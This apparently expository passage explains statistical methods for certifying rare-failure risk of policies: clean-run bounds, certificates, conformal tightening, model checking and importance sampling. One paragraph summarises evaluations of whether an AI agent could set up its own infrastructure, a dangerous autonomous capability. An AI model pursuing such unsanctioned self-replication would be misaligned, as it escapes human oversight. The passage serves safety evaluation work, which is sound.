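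The owner could test each component separately. To show with 95% confidence that all 1,000 are within the limit, each must have 299 clean runs, or 299,000 in total. This is enough because any component above the limit would pass its own test less than 5% of the time. Under a single average limit, a mixture of two policies is sufficient, and testing both takes only 598 runs.

Calculations that multiply probabilities are also invalid when one draw lasts for many attempts. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues study tests of whether an AI agent could complete a dangerous task, such as setting up its own infrastructure. The tester divides the task into steps and starts the agent several times at each one. Suppose the agent fails all ten times at each of four steps. If every failure sends it back to the beginning, its chance of completing the task within 169 attempts is at most 1%, with 97.5% confidence.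 If it keeps its progress after a failure, the same limit holds for only 10 attempts.

Both results assume that the chance of success at a step never exceeds the tested value, whatever has happened before. Suppose instead that a single hidden draw determines whether all attempts succeed or all fail, and that they succeed with probability 0.01. The agent then completes two steps with probability 0.01, although multiplying the separate probabilities gives 0.0001.

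### Why past opponents give no bound for a new one

If every past opponent has iced the south route, a robot that makes all its fast trips by the north route would pass three million test runs. If it makes fast trips on 20% of days, its risk against a new opponent who ices the north route is 0.02, twice the limit, and more runs against the old opponents cannot reveal this.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues can apply their test results to real use only if the tested probabilities are also upper limits in deployment. They call this the transport assumption, and their tests do not check it. It might hold on average if future opponents were drawn at random from the same population as past ones. Even then, a thousand runs against three opponents could provide little more evidence than three independent runs. And an opponent who studies the robot before choosing a strategy is not drawn at random.

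If the game is too large to calculate the worst-case risk directly, the owner can train an opponent to cause accidents. The worst-case risk is at least as high as the accident rate this opponent achieves, but a failed attack doesn't establish an upper bound.

### A certificate for every policy at once

Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, avoid a separate test for each policy. Their limit applies to the probability that a run's total discounted cost exceeds a budget. The learner samples every action in every state $n$ times and builds a set $\mathcal C_{s,a}$ of transition probabilities that are consistent with the samples. It then works backwards from the last step, always assuming the most dangerous probabilities in the set:

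$$\bar q_h(s,b)=\max_{p\in\mathcal C_{s,a}}\sum_{s'}p(s')\,\bar q_{h+1}(s',b').$$

Here $a$ is the policy's action, $b$ is the remaining budget and $b'$ is the budget after subtracting that action's cost. At the end, $\bar q$ is 1 if the budget is negative and 0 otherwise. The calculation rounds costs up and the starting budget down, so the result remains an upper bound on the risk.

If the sets contain the true probabilities, the bound holds for every policy in the class, including one the learner chose after seeing the data. Reusing the samples this way loosens the bound. For a single action with two possible outcomes, $n$ clean samples give a bound of about $(\ln n+3)/n$ instead of $3/n$, so a limit of one in a million takes about 20 million samples instead of three million.

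The method assumes finitely many states, known costs, a small known number of possible outcomes for each action, and the ability to sample any action in any state. Such sampling usually requires a simulator, so the certificate's reliability depends on the simulator's accuracy. The method also assumes a planner that can solve the remaining optimisation problem, and it covers only deterministic policies.

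Lu and Yi tested the method on a simulated power grid with a battery, where the limit on the probability of excessive overload was 0.15. With 1,500 samples per state and action, it returned a policy in 59 of 60 trials. With 5,000, it found the best policy in all 60. These results are encouraging, but the limit was 15 times as high as the robot owner's limit.

Randomised policies get a separate test on fresh runs. With a limit of 0.01 and a margin of 0.005, the test's formula requires about 295,000 runs, roughly a hundred times the 3,000 used in the test above.

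### Tightening the plan by measured errors

Conformal tightening suits a robot with an inaccurate model. Natraj, Sinopoli and Kantaros (2026), in *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics*, collect 100 planning problems, each with its own obstacles, start and goal. For each problem, they execute ten plans on the true system and record the largest distance between the planned and actual paths. They add infinity to these 100 distances as a 101st value. For a failure level $\alpha$, they choose the smallest distance that is at least as large as a share $1-\alpha$ of the 101 values. The planner then treats every obstacle as larger and the goal as smaller by that distance.

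On a new problem from the same source, the actual path stays within the chosen distance with probability at least $1-\alpha$. Natraj and colleagues stress that this does not guarantee the result for each task. With $\alpha=0.01$, the robot could fail every time on one problem in a hundred. The theorem also covers the worst of all feasible plans, while the experiments measured only ten plans per problem.

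The probability is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 100 calibration problems and a failure level of $\alpha=0.01$, the method uses the largest measured distance. The chance that more than 1% of new problems have a larger distance is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, by the same formula as for clean test runs. With the same 100 problems, a failure level below about 0.0099 makes the chosen distance infinite, so no plan is possible. A level of one in a million would require about a million calibration problems.

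The larger obstacles leave less free space, so the planner may also find no plan for some problems. The failures could be concentrated among the problems where it does find a plan. If it finds plans for half the problems, a failure level of 0.01 allows up to 2% of the executed plans to fail.

Natraj and colleagues tested required success rates from 30% to 90%. A simulated quadrotor completed about 55% of its tasks without tightening, about 80% at the lowest setting and all of them at the highest. They used only 100 test problems per setting, so the true failure rate could be as high as 3% even after a perfect score.

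### Calculating the risk from a model

If the owner has a model, a model checker can calculate the risk exactly. Chakraborty and colleagues describe a finite controller as a set of memory states with two rules, one for choosing the action and one for updating the memory after each observation. *Formal Verification of Noisy Quantum Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) explains how to include random actions, by combining the policy's probabilities with those of the model. The result is a Markov chain, a random process with no choices left to make. For a world state $s$ and memory state $n$, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is 1 if $s$ is unsafe, and otherwise

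$$v(s,n)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid n,o)\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s',n'),$$

where $o$ is the observation in state $s$ and $n'$ is the next memory state. The risk is the smallest non-negative solution of these linear equations.

This calculation covers every random draw and every violation in the model, including those a tester would not notice. A limit of one in a million is no harder to check than a limit of one in ten. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) applies the approach to learned policies. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) applies it to language models that choose each action from the current state alone.

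The answer is only as accurate as the model. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) shows how the model checker Storm can work with ranges of probabilities, such as a 10% to 30% chance of ice on a given day.

The other difficulty is the number of combinations of world state and memory state. A million world states and 50 memory states give 50 million combinations. A recurrent neural network stores its memory as a list of real numbers, so the number can be far larger. In *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Marzari and Marchesini (2026) therefore sample the memory contents that the trained policy can produce, and obtain statistical error bounds instead of an exact risk.

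### Making rare failures common in tests

Importance sampling changes the test conditions so that failures happen more often, then corrects for the change. If a condition $x$ has probability $P(x)$ in real use and $Q(x)$ in testing, each failure under that condition counts as $P(x)/Q(x)$ failures.

Suppose ice occurs on only one day in 10,000 and the robot always takes the fast route, giving a collision risk of 0.00001. The testers ice the road in half of 1,000 runs and expect about 50 collisions. Each collision has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimated risk is 50 × 0.0002/1,000 = 0.00001, with a typical error of about 14%. Ordinary testing would need about five million runs to be as accurate. To use this method, the testers have to think of ice as a hazard and know how common it is.

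Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) train a neural network to choose disturbances that cause failures (*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*). They use 50,000 simulated runs per estimate. Ordinary testing with that many runs would produce only about one to three failures.

| System | True failure rate per 100,000 runs | Mean error, ordinary testing | Mean error, their method |
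|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum | 2.0 | 81% | 6% |
| Car at a pedestrian crossing | 5.9 | 28% | 9% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 2.2 | 54% | 18% |
| Fighter jet avoiding the ground | 6.6 | 74% | 9% |

The reduction in runs depends on whether failures cluster. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, tested language models on variations of simple maths questions. For one model and question, 82% of the failures involved the fraction 2/7. Their method needed up to 156 times fewer runs than ordinary sampling, but in most cases the factor was between 1 and 17. The method also needs some failures to learn from, so where a million runs produced none, they could report only the ordinary bound, 5.3 in a million for their 99% interval.

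Uneven weights can waste much of the data. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports that a simulated four-legged robot failed about once in 2,800 runs, which was a strong reason to concentrate on risky conditions. But in tests of a physical robot arm, 50 weighted trials were worth only about 12 ordinary ones. Even 12 ordinary trials without a failure would leave a failure risk of up to 22% possible.

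The most serious error is to miss a way the policy can fail, and this may not be detectable from the estimate itself. In the pendulum task, a competing method sampled falls in only one of the two directions, and its estimate was 54% too low. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) describes a similar bias when a method misses the third of three failure regions.

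A common precaution is to take some of the test runs from ordinary conditions. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) do this in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* and prove an upper bound on the failure rate that holds for a finite number of runs. For a simulated quadrotor with a true failure rate of about 0.0137, a million runs gave a bound of 0.0138, compared with 0.0143 from ordinary testing.

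Importance sampling loses its advantage when no run fails. Dietrich and colleagues took 85% of their quadrotor runs from ordinary conditions. With that share and 95% confidence, their formula bounds the failure rate at about $10/N$ after $N$ clean runs, which is worse than the $3/N$ from ordinary sampling. A better formula could not help much, because a kind of failure that nobody suspected would turn up only in the ordinary runs, at its natural rate. The bound on such a failure can be no lower than $3/(0.85N)$, or about $3.5/N$. Importance sampling can therefore show that a policy meets a limit of one in a million with far fewer than three million runs only if the owner has other reasons to rule out failures outside the conditions that the tests concentrate on.
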